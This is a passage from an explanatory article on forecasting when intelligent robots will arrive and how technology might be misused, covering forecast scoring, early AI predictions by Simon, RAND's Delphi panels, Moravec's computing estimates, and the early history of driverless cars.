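# Forecasting when intelligent robots will arrive and how far technology will be used for harm

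## What these forecasts claim and how they are checked

A technology forecast is a statement about what machines will do, or what people will do with machines, by some future time. Engineers, economists, officials and company founders have published forecasts about intelligent robots since the 1950s. Others have forecast harm: how many states would build nuclear weapons, how criminals would use artificial intelligence, and how soon armies would let a weapon choose its own targets. A few of these forecasts included a date and a precise test, but many included neither, and people still argue over whether those came true.

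### What "intelligent robot" can mean

Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) defines a robot as a built object that senses itself or its surroundings and acts physically on the world. This definition covers factory arms, drones and humanoid robots, which have a roughly human shape, usually with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. It also covers machines with no artificial intelligence, such as early robotic vacuum cleaners. What "intelligent robot" means therefore depends mostly on the word "intelligent", and people use the term for at least three different kinds of machine.

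A machine that does one task in a laboratory is the easiest to build. Engineers can often make one work through sheer effort. They steer the robot through the task remotely (teleoperation) many times, then train a neural network on the recordings. The startup Physical Intelligence needed 176 recorded examples, about eight hours of data, to get a robot to turn a sock inside out, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). Companies have shown both robots controlled by a network and robots controlled by a hidden operator, so anyone watching a demonstration has to ask which is moving the arms.

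A machine that does many tasks in unfamiliar places is much harder to build. Understanding AI describes a robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse that took boxes off a shelf and dropped them down a chute, at around 40 seconds a box. The manufacturer had to train the robot on each new product, which the company said took five minutes. In *X2Real* (2026), a set of robot tests in simulation, one model had a success rate of 53.9% in scenes like those it was trained on and 34.3% after the testers changed the scenes.

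Forecasts may also concern a machine that replaces a worker at lower cost, which is usually what people have in mind when they worry about jobs. Such a machine needs endurance as much as skill. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* notes that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years. Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoids, found a fault that no laboratory demonstration would have revealed. A circuit board in its robots' legs flexed slightly with use, and after thousands of steps, crouching would unplug a cable and the robot would fall over.

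The price of a robot can also be a misleading guide to the cost of deploying it. In *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, Jacobs quotes Ani Kelkar, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, who estimates that about $20 of every $100 spent on deploying robots buys the robot and the rest goes on safety systems. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree fell 72% between 2023 and 2025. If Kelkar's split held for humanoids, that fall would take about $14 off the $100. It may not hold, since humanoids are lighter than factory arms and might need less protection around them.

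In late 2026, software is far ahead of machinery. Language models have improved very fast on written tasks, and researchers have begun using them to control robots. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) did this in simulation with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*. On 14 tasks that they picked because Astra did better on them, it met 64% of the goal conditions on average, against 11% for their purpose-trained robot network. Physical robots remain much less reliable at ordinary chores. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure, a Californian company, says its humanoids completed 56% of trials of tidying, towel-folding and bed-making in 30 homes new to them.

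### Capability dates and deployment dates

The capability date is when a machine first performs a task to a stated standard. The deployment date, which can be decades later, is when machines doing that task are in regular use at a stated scale.

Whether a forecast about robots was right can depend on which milestone it named. Suppose a household robot clears the dinner table and loads the dishwasher unaided in a test kitchen in May 2029, succeeding nine times out of ten, and the millionth household starts using one daily in 2037. If Ana had predicted in 2026 that a robot would load a dishwasher unaided by 2030, she would have been right. If Ben had predicted that robots would do the dishes in a million homes by 2030, he would have been seven years early. Had both written only "robots will do the dishes by 2030", one reader could call them right because of the test kitchen, and another could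 call them wrong because few homes had such a robot. A sceptic's forecast that "no robot will do the dishes before 2035" would be just as ambiguous, since it would be wrong if the test kitchen counted and right if only widespread home use did.

Some of the delay between demonstrating a robot and deploying it comes from finding out how a method fails. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a new technology reach a deployed robot less than ten years after the laboratory demonstration. The rest of the delay comes from manufacturing. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, while billions of people do physical work. With an unlimited budget,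 a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The world's current output of precision gearboxes, which sit in a robot's joints and reduce a motor's speed to increase its force, would limit production to roughly 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry used any. A forecaster could therefore predict the capability date exactly and still be wrong about deployment by years.

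### How people arrive at a date

Trend extrapolation means extending a measured curve into the future. According to Denain and Rivière, yearly production of humanoid robots doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025. If that continued, production would rise from 16,000 in 2025 to around 75 million in 2031. The result is very sensitive to the growth rate. If production doubled every nine months instead, it would reach about 4 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière distrust this particular curve because it starts from almost nothing and because most buyers so far have wanted the robots for research or marketing.

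Another way is to start with a reference class, a set of similar past cases, before considering the details of the case at hand. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. If 3 of 20 comparable appliances reached a million homes within five years of going on sale, 15% is a sensible starting estimate for the next one, which the forecaster then adjusts. The weakness of this method is that forecasters must judge which cases are comparable. For the speed of a robot build-up, Denain and Rivière looked at sudden surges in demand, mostly from wars. American synthetic rubber production went from no growth to multiplying 4.65-fold a year in the Second World War, whereas the war in Ukraine raised the yearly growth of small piloted drones only from 11% to 32%. From the cases they judged closest, they derived a figure of 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, assuming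 that demand surged at the end of 2027. When they counted factories and gearboxes instead, they called 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, so changing the method alone changed their answer several-fold.

Most published dates rest on individual judgement. In 2026, Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, told Hindustan Times that a robot able to assemble other robots like itself was less than two years away. The same year, Understanding AI expected the obstacles facing humanoid workers to take many years, perhaps decades, to overcome. An expert may know things that a trend curve leaves out, but outsiders cannot easily check the reasoning, and a founder has a stake in the answer. The two forecasts may not conflict, because Gajewski's is roughly about when a robot will be able to do something, and Understanding AI's is about when robots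 will be deployed.

Surveys put the same question to many people and usually report the median, which has half the answers above it and half below. Respondents face no penalty for being wrong. Organisers of forecasting tournaments try to fix this by posing many questions with deadlines and scoring every participant to learn who has been accurate. A superforecaster is someone with a proven record of accuracy on such questions. Organisers can build these records only on questions that settle fairly soon, and it is unclear how far the skill carries over to forecasts twenty years ahead.

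Company plans look like forecasts, but companies also use them to attract investors and hurry suppliers. Agility's factory makes between 150 and 500 humanoids a year, and the company's stated target is 10,000. Denain and Rivière assumed that 60% of the target was realistic. Some discount is reasonable for any company plan, but its size should be based on how earlier plans turned out.

### Probabilities, tests and scores

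The forecast "household robots will arrive in 2034" leaves out how sure the forecaster is. A probability distribution includes this by spreading 100% over the possible dates. The forecaster might give 10% to arrival by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2034 and 80% by the end of 2045, with the last 20% for later or never. Her median is 2034. A colleague with the same median might put 90% of his probability between 2032 and 2036. Both would tell a journalist "2034", but if the robots arrive in 2044, her forecast will look respectable and his will look bad.

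The two need a resolution criterion, a written test that decides whether a forecast came true, before they can say that the robots "arrived". For the dishwasher robot, it would have to specify how many homes to test, whether the robot had seen them before, how many broken plates to allow, whether a remote operator may help, and who judges. These choices change results a great deal. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, the simulated household contest that Larchenko and colleagues entered, a robot gets a full success only if it meets every goal condition within one and a half times the average length of the human demonstrations. Otherwise it earns partial credit for the conditions it did meet. Their public entry scored about 45% with partial credit and 27% on full successes. A forecast that "robots will manage 40% of household tasks in simulation" would therefore be true of that entry if partial credit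 counted and false if only full successes did.

With the test fixed, a forecast can earn a score. The usual one goes back to Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for forecasts of rain. For a yes-or-no event the modern version is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event that then fails to happen scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Had she said 50%, she would have scored 0.25, and 0.25 again if the event had happened. Saying 90% and being right scores 0.01. Averaging over many forecasts gives a person's record. (Brier's original formula also adds the squared gap for the opposite outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2 and its values are double the modern ones.)

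Brier designed his score, for which lower is better, so that forecasters could not expect to improve it by saying something other than what they believed. If the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster says p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She controls only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q. If she believes the chance is 70% and says so, her expected score is 0.21. Rounding up to 100% raises it to 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 she would expect from saying 50%.

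A score also needs a baseline for comparison. In Brier's worked example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and the forecaster's score, halved to match the modern scale, was 0.095. Someone with no skill who knew only the base rate and said 30% every time would have scored 0.21. For robots, the baseline might be someone who says "not this year" every year.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 80% of the things a calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely occur. Judging calibration takes many forecasts. One failure at 90% proves little, since one in ten such forecasts should fail, but ten failures out of twenty would be strong evidence of poor calibration. As Brier pointed out, calibration is also not enough. Someone who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 30% of days, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide when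 to take an umbrella. The most useful forecasts are close to 0% or 100% and turn out to be right. Public forecasts about robots rarely include a probability, so the studies that score them in bulk mostly have to count hits and misses.

### What a forecast of harm needs

Predicting when robots will be used for harm takes more than a date for when they will be capable of it. Someone must want to do harm and get access to the technology, and the defences against it must fail. The forecaster also has to say how severe the harm must be to count, because "harm from robots" could mean anything from a minor injury to many deaths.

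Suppose, again as pure invention, that household robots exist and the question is whether criminals will take over some of them within ten years and injure people. Let the chance that a group seriously tries be 60%. If one tries, let the chance that it gets into the control system be 30%. If it gets in, let the chance that the robots' safety limits and the company's monitoring both fail be 20%. The probability of the whole chain is

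0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036

or 3.6%. Each number after the first has to be conditional on the steps before it. A group good enough to get into the control system is probably also better than average at dodging the monitoring, and a forecaster who used the failure rate against ordinary intruders would come out too low. Errors compound as well: halve all three numbers and the answer drops to 0.45%, an eighth of what it was. And the chain describes a single attempt. With ten independent groups all certain to try, each with the same 6% chance of getting through (0.3 × 0.2), the chance that at least one succeeds is about 46%. Forecasts of misuse can therefore go badly wrong on how many people want to do a thing, even when they are right about how hard it is.

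Severity has to be estimated separately from probability, because a 3.6% chance of five injuries calls for different precautions than a 3.6% chance of five thousand. The Brier score is also little help in judging forecasts of rare disasters. If the disaster does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 5% scores 0.0025. The difference is trivial, even though the two forecasts might justify very different budgets.

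Forecasts of harm are also hard to check because people may act on them. A self-defeating forecast is a warning that leads people to prevent what it predicted. Before the year 2000, programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail when the date rolled over to 00. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. Someone who had put a 90% chance on widespread failures would get a poor Brier score of 0.81, perhaps because the warning worked. But no disaster follows a baseless warning either, and the people who gave it have an incentive to claim afterwards that they averted one.

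When a predicted harm doesn't happen, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the warning was mistaken or led people to prevent the harm. An investigator has to look at what people did after the warning, and whether those who ignored it fared worse. Forecasters can help by giving two probabilities in advance, say 40% if nobody acts and 5% if repairs go ahead. Only the probability for the condition that occurs can be tested, but later readers will know which one that is.

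## Early forecasts: Herbert Simon, the RAND panel and Hans Moravec

The best-known early forecasts about thinking machines are four from *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), an address Herbert Simon wrote with his colleague Allen Newell. Simon, who studied decision-making at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, delivered it at a conference banquet on 14 November 1957. Each prediction had a ten-year limit, which ran out in November 1967. Some later accounts date the speech to 1956, which would put the deadline a year too early.

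*Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997) reprints all four predictions. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about what such programs do.

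None of this had happened by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after the speech, in a match that was not for the title. The closest case Sullivan could find for the theorem prediction was from 1996, when software at Argonne National Laboratory solved the Robbins problem, which had puzzled mathematicians for more than 60 years. The software proved the result but did not discover it, since Herbert Robbins had posed the question in the 1930s. AI systems have gone much further since, though people can still argue over which theorems are "important". The music prediction is harder to date. In the 1990s the composer David Cope had programs whose imitations of Bach fooled some listeners, but critics disagreed about their quality. The psychology prediction failed. Computer models of the mind became influential, but most psychological theories never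 took that form.

### Why Simon was so confident

Simon and Newell had recently written the Logic Theorist with the programmer Cliff Shaw. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, they tried to publish the results with the program listed as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* would not publish them. In the 1958 paper, Simon and Newell wrote that there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create", and that these would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future".

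They were extrapolating from a single advance. Computers had gone from proving nothing to proving textbook theorems in a year or two, but nobody could know how many more advances of that size a world championship would require. People who knew chess well were less impressed. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess expert who laughed when he read about the program behind the chess prediction, because he knew too much about chess.

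Simon went further in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, where he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. The forecast failed by a wide margin. It concerned what machines would be able to do, not what would be on the market, but in 1985 even laboratories had no robot that could work as a plumber. Simon had been more careful in a 1960 essay on what companies would look like in 1985, where he argued that people would keep their advantage longest in the flexible use of their eyes, hands and legs. That argument has held up much better than his twenty-year forecast.

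The shortest forecast of the period may be a misquotation. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. It would be able to grease a car and tell a joke, and within months it would reach the level of a genius. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him, so the forecast, though badly wrong, is poor evidence of what he believed. Darrach also reported that other researchers thought the dates too early and commonly gave fifteen years, which was also too soon.

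### Dreyfus and Lighthill

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, attacked these forecasts before their deadlines had passed. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper he wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1965, he argued that researchers kept getting a dramatic result on a simple version of a problem, announcing that the full version was near, and then making little progress. He compared them to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. He thought progress stalled because programs of the time worked through explicit rules and lists, and adding more of these would not reproduce human skill. A good chess player, he argued, notices the promising part of the board without listing all the moves, and a listener understands an ambiguous sentence from the situation.

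AI researchers answered Dreyfus with both arguments and a chess program. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long memo in 1968 accusing him of a string of fallacies. The year before, Mac Hack, a program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, had beaten Dreyfus, who had made much of a chess program losing to a ten-year-old. The loss was embarrassing for him, but beating an amateur was far short of the championship Simon had predicted for that year. Dreyfus was right that this would not happen within the decade, but he was less right about chess itself, because Deep Blue later won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, the approach he had thought inadequate. He also gave no dates of his own, so his forecasts are hard to score.

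In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field, and it published his report in 1973. Lighthill found useful work in industrial automation and in computer models of the nervous system, but he was scathing about the research meant to join the two, which included building general-purpose robots. His main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. The number of possibilities a program must consider multiplies with each step it looks ahead, so a method that works on a toy problem can fail completely on a real one. He was also reacting to forecasts he did not believe. Respected scientists had written to him that human-level machines were possible in the 1980s and superhuman ones by 2000.

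John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start and that much of their work aimed at limiting it. He also objected to Lighthill's categories because one could study intelligence for its own sake, without serving factories or brain science. Donald Michie, who led the work at Edinburgh, could point to Freddy, a robot there that assembled a toy from a jumbled pile of parts.

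Lighthill's scepticism about the 1980s and 2000 was justified. But Britain cut its support for AI research after his report, so he may have helped bring about the outcome he expected. The cuts cannot explain much of that outcome, because American laboratories kept more of their funding for longer and did not build human-level machines either.

### The RAND panel and the Delphi method

RAND, a Californian research institute that worked mainly for the US military, had meanwhile tried a more systematic method than relying on one famous person's forecast. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) describe a year-long exercise that looked up to fifty years ahead. They set up six panels, which covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. They invited about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire,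 including 35 RAND staff and 7 RAND consultants. A panel typically returned 14 or 15 questionnaires per round.

Each panel answered four questionnaires by post, about two months apart. This method, called Delphi, keeps experts from meeting. Gordon and Helmer wanted to avoid the usual problems of committees, such as people deferring to a prominent colleague or refusing to abandon an opinion they had stated in public.

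In the first round, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel to list inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. They merged the answers into 49 items. In the second round, each expert divided 100% probability among a set of time periods for every item. The organisers used this to calculate the year by which each expert gave the item an even chance of happening, then took the median and quartiles of those years. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to 1988.

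In the third round the organisers announced which items had a reasonable consensus and invited anyone who strongly disagreed to give a reason. They also asked again about 17 of the disputed items, often with new wording. In the fourth round the panel saw the majority view on each remaining item alongside the minority's reasons, then estimated again.

Opinions converged on the questions that the organisers repeated, and the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to five-eighths of its original size. This does not show that the forecasts were accurate, and some of the convergence came from changes to the questions rather than from experts changing their minds. The organisers first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the automation panel answered "never". They replaced this with a question about a machine that could comprehend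 standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was then 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the last round they added that "comprehend" meant only the ability to answer printed questions in English, and the median became 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000.

The median forecast for the widespread use of drugs to change personality moved from 2050 to 2000 to 1983 over three rounds in about four months. Gordon and Helmer also tightened the wording of this item, and the panels' membership kept changing, so they could not say how much of the shift came from persuasion. They admitted that many of their questions, perhaps most, were ambiguous.

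The experts' answers varied more for events they expected later. For an event with a median date *x* years away, the middle half of the answers ran on average from ⅔*x* to 1⅔*x* years away. If the median date was 2000, 36 years ahead, the middle half would run from about 1988 to 2024. The year by which experts were 90% confident of an event was typically 1.8 times as far off as the year by which they gave it an even chance. At that ratio, experts who gave the IQ machine an even chance by 1990 would be 90% confident of it by about 2011.

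### What the panels expected and what happened

The automation panel's robot item was the widespread use of robots for refuse collection, as "household slaves", as sewer inspectors and so on. Gordon and Helmer list the panel's 25 items in order of median date, and this one comes between an item dated 1979 and the IQ machine, dated 1990. Their prose is less clear about the timing, because their sketch of the year 2000 has machines performing many menial services, but household robots appear by name only in a much looser sketch of 2100. Others also expected household robots by 2000, and Time's 1966 essay *The Futurists* describes ones that would wash dishes, clean windows and cut the grass.

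No robot of that kind was in widespread use by 1990 or 2000. On a generous reading, robotic vacuum cleaners fulfilled part of the forecast in the 2000s, and sewer engineers now routinely send remote-controlled camera vehicles down pipes. The forecast covered jobs of very different difficulty, so it did not come true on a single date. The IQ machine did not exist by 1990 either. Language models can now read such tests and do well on many of them, so that forecast was more than thirty years early.

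The panel also expected automated searches of legal information in the 1970s, and the Lexis service began selling them in 1973. It expected automatic translation with correct grammar in the same decade, but translation of that quality arrived only with neural networks in the 2010s. The panel's forecasts were accurate for machines that retrieve stored records but far too early for machines that had to understand a sentence or find their way around a kitchen.

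The panel also expected automation of office work to displace a quarter of the workforce during the 1970s, and one in three members predicted social upheaval. American employment instead grew by about 40% between 1964 and 1979. Total employment can grow even as old jobs disappear, but nothing on the predicted scale occurred.

In RAND's own retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) counts translation, artificial organs and oral contraception among the successes. She mostly scores whether things happened at all, and many of the predictions look less accurate when judged by their predicted dates. She identifies population as a clear miss, because the panel's figures gave about 8 billion people by 2100 and the world already had 7.8 billion when she wrote.

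The war panel answered in probabilities, which makes its forecast more informative than Simon's. Its median estimate for a major war, which the first questionnaire described as a confrontation between at least two great powers, was 10% within ten years. Gordon and Helmer report the estimate for 25 years as 25% in their summary and 20% in a later discussion, where they call even that risk intolerable. The panel thought war would most likely grow out of a political crisis (45%) or an existing small war (37%). It gave accident 11% and a surprise attack only 7%.

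No such war had broken out by 1989. That gives the ten-year forecast a Brier score of 0.01 and the 25-year forecast a score of 0.04 or 0.06, depending on which median is used. These are good scores, but they cannot show whether the real risk was 2%, 20% or 40%.

The warning may also have been partly self-defeating, since the panel was also asked what would make war less likely. Its favoured measures included better control over nuclear weapons, missiles that could survive an attack and so did not need to be fired in a hurry, and an agreement between Washington and Moscow to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The two governments pursued versions of all three. The panel thought its measures would work, but Gordon and Helmer give two very different figures for the size of the effect. The group's median estimate of the likelihood of war in the next ten years fell by 75% when respondents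 assumed vigorous action, but the median reduction among individual members was only 25%.

Gordon and Helmer also worked out what to do about forecasts that change their own outcome. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of an event once someone has announced that its probability is *x*. If the announcement has no effect, *f*(*x*) is the same for every *x*. If it is self-fulfilling, *f* rises with *x*, and if it is self-defeating, *f* falls. A forecaster can still make an honest statement by finding a value *x*₀ at which

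*f*(*x*₀) = *x*₀

Suppose that the chance of war is 30% if experts announce no danger, and that each percentage point they announce scares governments into lowering it by half a point. Then *f*(*x*) = 0.3 − 0.5*x*, and the consistent forecast is 20%. Announcing 30% would bring the true chance down to 15%. In practice, nobody knows the shape of *f*.

The weapons panel faced a related problem, because when a weapon arrives depends on how badly a government wants it. Members proposed 58 developments, from laser range-finders and robot sentries to mind reading, and 32 remained after the early rounds. For most of those, the panel gave one date if work continued as usual and another if a government ordered a crash programme. For more than half, the panel expected a crash programme to at least halve the wait. In the last round Gordon and Helmer asked for a single date, so the experts had to guess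 at politics as well as engineering, and they agreed noticeably less. The panel expected ground-launched defences against long-range missiles to be quite effective by 1984. The United States opened such a system in 1975 but shut it within months.

### Moravec's calculation

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to base his forecasts on measurement instead of opinion. He assumed that the growth of computing power determines how soon intelligent machines arrive. If so, a forecaster needs to know only how much computing a brain does and when that much will be affordable.

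He started with the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because scientists understood its job fairly well and he had spent years programming computers to do similar work. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an online extract from his book *Robot*, sets out the steps. The human retina sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, and each fibre reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. It handles about ten such images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

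1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1,000,000,000

instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).

Moravec then scaled this up to the brain by comparing weights, in a passage that the Foresight Institute quotes. The brain weighs 1,500 grams and the retina's processing circuitry 0.02 grams, a ratio of 75,000. Multiplying by that ratio gives 75 million MIPS, which he rounded up to 100 million, or 100 trillion instructions a second. In *Robot* he compared volumes instead, got a ratio of about 100,000, and also arrived at 100 million MIPS.

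In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to a task as unnatural as chess. This is weak support for the estimate, since nobody had measured that fraction and a different guess would have supported a different estimate.

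Moravec's estimate depends most on the assumption that a program which produces the same output as the retina does the same amount of work. Simulating the cells themselves would take far more computation. A 1985 article in *Byte* magazine, quoted in a Physics Forums thread also titled *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that a Cray supercomputer would need several minutes to simulate a hundredth of a second in the life of one retinal cell. If "several" means three, and the Cray did 100 million operations a second, then simulating the retina's ten million cells in real time would take more than ten billion times Moravec's figure for the retina. The Foresight Institute counts up to 100 billion neurons in the brain, with up to 10,000 connections each, firing up to 100 times a second. That gives up to 10¹⁷ events a second, a thousand times Moravec's total for the brain.

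Because computing got cheaper so fast, even large errors in the estimate move the date only moderately. Moravec had found in 1974 that the cost of a transistor was falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, an error of a factor of a thousand shifts the date by fifteen years, and the *Byte* figure would shift it by fifty.

Moravec's dates also changed over time, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). In the early 1970s he estimated the brain's computing power at a trillion operations a second and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a computer that powerful in about ten years. By the end of the decade no such effort was coming, and he expected a suitable supercomputer in about twenty years. For *Mind Children* (1988) he based his estimate on the retina and the number of neurons, which raised it to 10 trillion, and he expected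 a $10,000 computer to reach that level by about 2020 or 2030. For *Robot* he raised the requirement to 100 trillion, but computing had been getting cheaper faster than he had assumed, so he expected a $1,000 machine to reach it in about 2030.

These estimates annoyed colleagues at first because they seemed so pessimistic. McCarthy, who was Moravec's adviser at Stanford, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

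### The computers came on time and the robots did not

Moravec made separate forecasts about computers and robots. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to have hardware equal to the brain in the 2020s. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for $1,599 that performs about 80 trillion calculations a second. A thousand dollars in 1998 had the buying power of about $1,800 in 2022, so the card alone comes close to his target, though a buyer also needs a computer to put it in. An ordinary desktop processor still falls short by a factor of roughly a hundred, so the match depends on counting graphics chips, which do many simple calculations in parallel. Neural networks run well on these chips, so it seems fair to count them and to call the hardware forecast, made more than twenty years ahead, about right.

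The robot forecast came in four generations, which Moravec described in *Robot*. Each would have about thirty times the computing power of the last.

| Target year | Computing power | Comparable animal | What the robot would add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | about 3,000 MIPS | lizard | Moving, seeing and handling objects well enough to run programs for many chores |
| 2020 | about 100,000 MIPS | mouse | Learning from success and failure on the job |
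| 2030 | about 3 million MIPS | monkey | Simulating the world and rehearsing actions before trying them |
| 2040 | about 100 million MIPS | human | Reasoning in the abstract |

Enough computing power for the first generation was available well before 2010. By that year Intel's fastest desktop processor exceeded 100,000 MIPS on a common test, which was enough for the second generation. But no general-purpose household robot was on the market. Millions of homes had a robotic vacuum cleaner, which did one job. Willow Garage's PR2, the most capable research robot of the time, cost about $400,000. When Berkeley researchers taught one to fold towels in 2010, it took around 25 minutes per towel.

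The second generation did not arrive in 2020 either. Judging by Figure's home trials, robots in 2026 still do not reliably meet even the first generation's standard. The last two target dates have not yet passed.

Moravec had a partial success with Seegrid, a company he helped to found. He says that in 2004 it was building vehicles that steered themselves by sight using about a billion operations a second, which he equated with the brainpower of a guppy. Such vehicles now move goods around warehouses, but each does a narrow job in a building arranged to suit it.

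Moravec's scheme got the order of events wrong, which is a bigger problem than the delays. He expected robots to progress from lizard-level to human-level intelligence, with abstract reasoning coming last. Instead, computers learned to write essays and solve hard mathematical problems while robots still had trouble with laundry, so some of the abilities he forecast for 2040 arrived before those he forecast for 2010.

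Moravec's premise still has some merit. He complained that AI researchers were stuck with computers of about 1 MIPS for decades because falling costs were used to make machines cheaper rather than faster. When researchers got more computing power in the 1990s, robots began to do things like drive long distances at speed. Modern neural networks also needed a great deal of computing before they worked well. Cheap computing seems to have been necessary for intelligent robots, but not enough to produce them.

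### Moravec's paradox

Oddly, Moravec is also famous for explaining why his robot forecast might fail in the way it did. In *Mind Children* he observed that it is fairly easy to get a computer to perform like an adult on an intelligence test or at draughts, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving around. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec explained the paradox through evolution. Animals have been seeing, moving and grabbing things for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to die. The machinery for this takes up much of the brain and works without conscious effort, which is why people underrate it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps only 100,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to make people good at it. A task that feels easy may therefore need far more computing than one that feels hard. This is why he started his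 calculation with the eye instead of with logic or chess. He expected sufficiently powerful computers to overcome the difficulty, so the paradox never made him pessimistic about when intelligent robots would arrive.

The paradox was a useful but not completely reliable guide to the following decades. Computers became good at recognising objects in photographs in the 2010s, several years before they could hold a sensible conversation, so perception did not always come last. Robots' ability to handle objects has fitted the paradox much better.

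Some critics, including the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, doubt that there is a general pattern. Narayanan has argued that nobody has properly tested the paradox. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as adding two small numbers, and others are hard for both, such as predicting wars. People rarely mention these because they are unsurprising. They remember the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, and those examples alone will always make it look as though what is hard for people is easy for computers, and vice versa. This is a good objection to treating the paradox as a law for tasks that nobody has tried to automate, but it does less to explain why robots in particular took so long.

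Another explanation for the difference is a shortage of data. Language models learned from a vast amount of text that people had already written, but no comparable record exists of what hands feel and do. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and he called this robotics' data gap. If a lack of examples is the main obstacle, companies could close much of the gap by putting more robots to work and recording what they do, and past delays would be a poor guide to future ones. More examples might help only slowly, however, if evolution made movement intrinsically hard to compute.

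## Driverless cars: announced dates and actual service

The driverless car is the best-documented case of a robot that companies promised, delayed and then partly delivered. In one respect it is easier to build than a household robot, because it mostly has to avoid objects rather than handle them. Even so, thirteen years passed between the first convincing demonstration in traffic and the first driverless taxi service open to the public.

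### The DARPA challenges

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held its first race for driverless vehicles in March 2004. It offered $1 million for the fastest run over a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after about seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005 over a 132-mile course. Five vehicles finished, and the one from Stanford University won in just under seven hours.

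The third contest, in November 2007, took place on the streets of a disused air base in California. Vehicles had to cover about 60 miles in under six hours while obeying traffic rules and sharing the road with each other and with cars driven by professionals. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course, and Carnegie Mellon won. The course had no pedestrians or traffic lights.

In under four years, driverless cars had gone from covering seven miles of empty desert to driving in traffic for an afternoon, and it was easy to extrapolate from that progress. Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams, and in 2009 it started the project that became Waymo, now a sister company of Google.

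### The promises

Car makers and technology companies began announcing dates a few years later. These are some of the best known.

| Made | By | Promise | Due | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people will be able to experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020 |
| 2013 | Nissan | Commercially viable self-driving in several models | 2020 | Nissan sold driver assistance that needs an attentive driver |
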